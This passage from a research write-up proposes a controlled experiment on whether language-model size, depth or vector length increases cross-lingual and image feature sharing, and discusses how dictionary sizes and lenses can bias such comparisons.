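None of these model families is ideal for comparing sizes. The newer families' training data is private, so outsiders can't check whether every size was trained on the same text.

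Neuronpedia also offers Jacobian lenses for models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. Lenses don't require researchers to choose a dictionary size, which removes one source of bias. But the GPT-2 results suggest that researchers should check how well the lens fits each model before they compare models of different sizes.

Comparisons between model sizes also depend on how ready-made dictionaries were built. Karne used 16,384 features at every size of Gemma 3, so the larger models had fewer features for each number in their internal vectors. *Qwen-Scope* instead uses 16 features per number in its dictionaries for Qwen's standard models, or about 32,000 for Qwen3-1.7B and 64,000 for Qwen3-8B. Either rule can bias a comparison between sizes. The dictionaries for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 also come from an instruction-tuned version, while those for the 2- and 9-billion-parameter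 versions come from untuned models, so size isn't the only difference between the models in this series.

### An experiment that would isolate size

A direct test would train new models that differ only in their number of layers and the length of their vectors. In a standard design, leaving out the vocabulary,

parameters ≈ 12 × layers × (vector length)²

Quadrupling the number of layers adds as many parameters as doubling the length of the vectors. Four models are enough to separate the effect of more layers from the effect of longer vectors.

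| Layers | Vector length | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,048 | 0.8 billion |
| 64 | 2,048 | 3.2 billion |
| 16 | 4,096 | 3.2 billion |
| 64 | 4,096 | 12.9 billion |

The two middle models have the same number of parameters. If the one with 64 layers shares more features, depth matters as well as parameter count. If both share about the same amount, and more than the smallest model, parameter count becomes a better explanation than depth.

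All four models would use the same tokenizer and train on the same 320 billion tokens in the same order. The text would be split equally among English, French, Chinese, Arabic and Serbian, with Serbian in both its scripts, and some of it would be paired with images. Each model would be trained three times from different random starting points, because a difference between two single runs could be due to chance.

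Checkpoints would then allow three comparisons:

- **After the same number of tokens.** This shows the total effect of size on models with the same experience.
- **After the same number of tokens per parameter.** The smallest model reaches about 25 tokens per parameter after 20 billion tokens, and the largest after 320 billion. This matches how much text each model has had to fit into its parameters.
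- **At the same loss.** This matches how well the models predict text. If the larger ones share more in the first comparison but not in this one, size probably increases sharing by helping a model learn faster.

To measure sharing, researchers would run translated passages of equal length through every model, along with unrelated passages as a baseline. They would remove names and numerals that are spelled alike across languages. For images, they would run the same test with photographs and the names of the things in them. They would build two kinds of dictionary for each model, one with a fixed number of features and one with a number that grows with vector length. A trend that appears with only one kind is probably an artefact of the dictionary.

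Besides counting active features, the researchers would need to test what the features do. For a sample of concepts, they would take the features from text in one language, or from a picture, and swap them in while the model writes in each of the other languages. They would then repeat the test with the complete internal state, including the part that the feature dictionary leaves out. If the full state carries the concept into another language and the features don't, the dictionary has missed something, and the features' failure is weak evidence about the model itself.

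Training a model takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so the twelve runs would need about 1.2 × 10²³ calculations, around a seventh of the number used to train the largest Llama-2 model. That is too much for most university groups but modest for a large developer.

A first step that takes fewer resources would be to apply the same passages, pictures and swaps to the three versions of Gemma 3 that accept images, using the existing dictionaries. The training data would still differ, since Google trained the larger versions on more text. But if sharing did not increase with both more parameters and more text, the claim that it grows with size would be doubtful, at least for this family.
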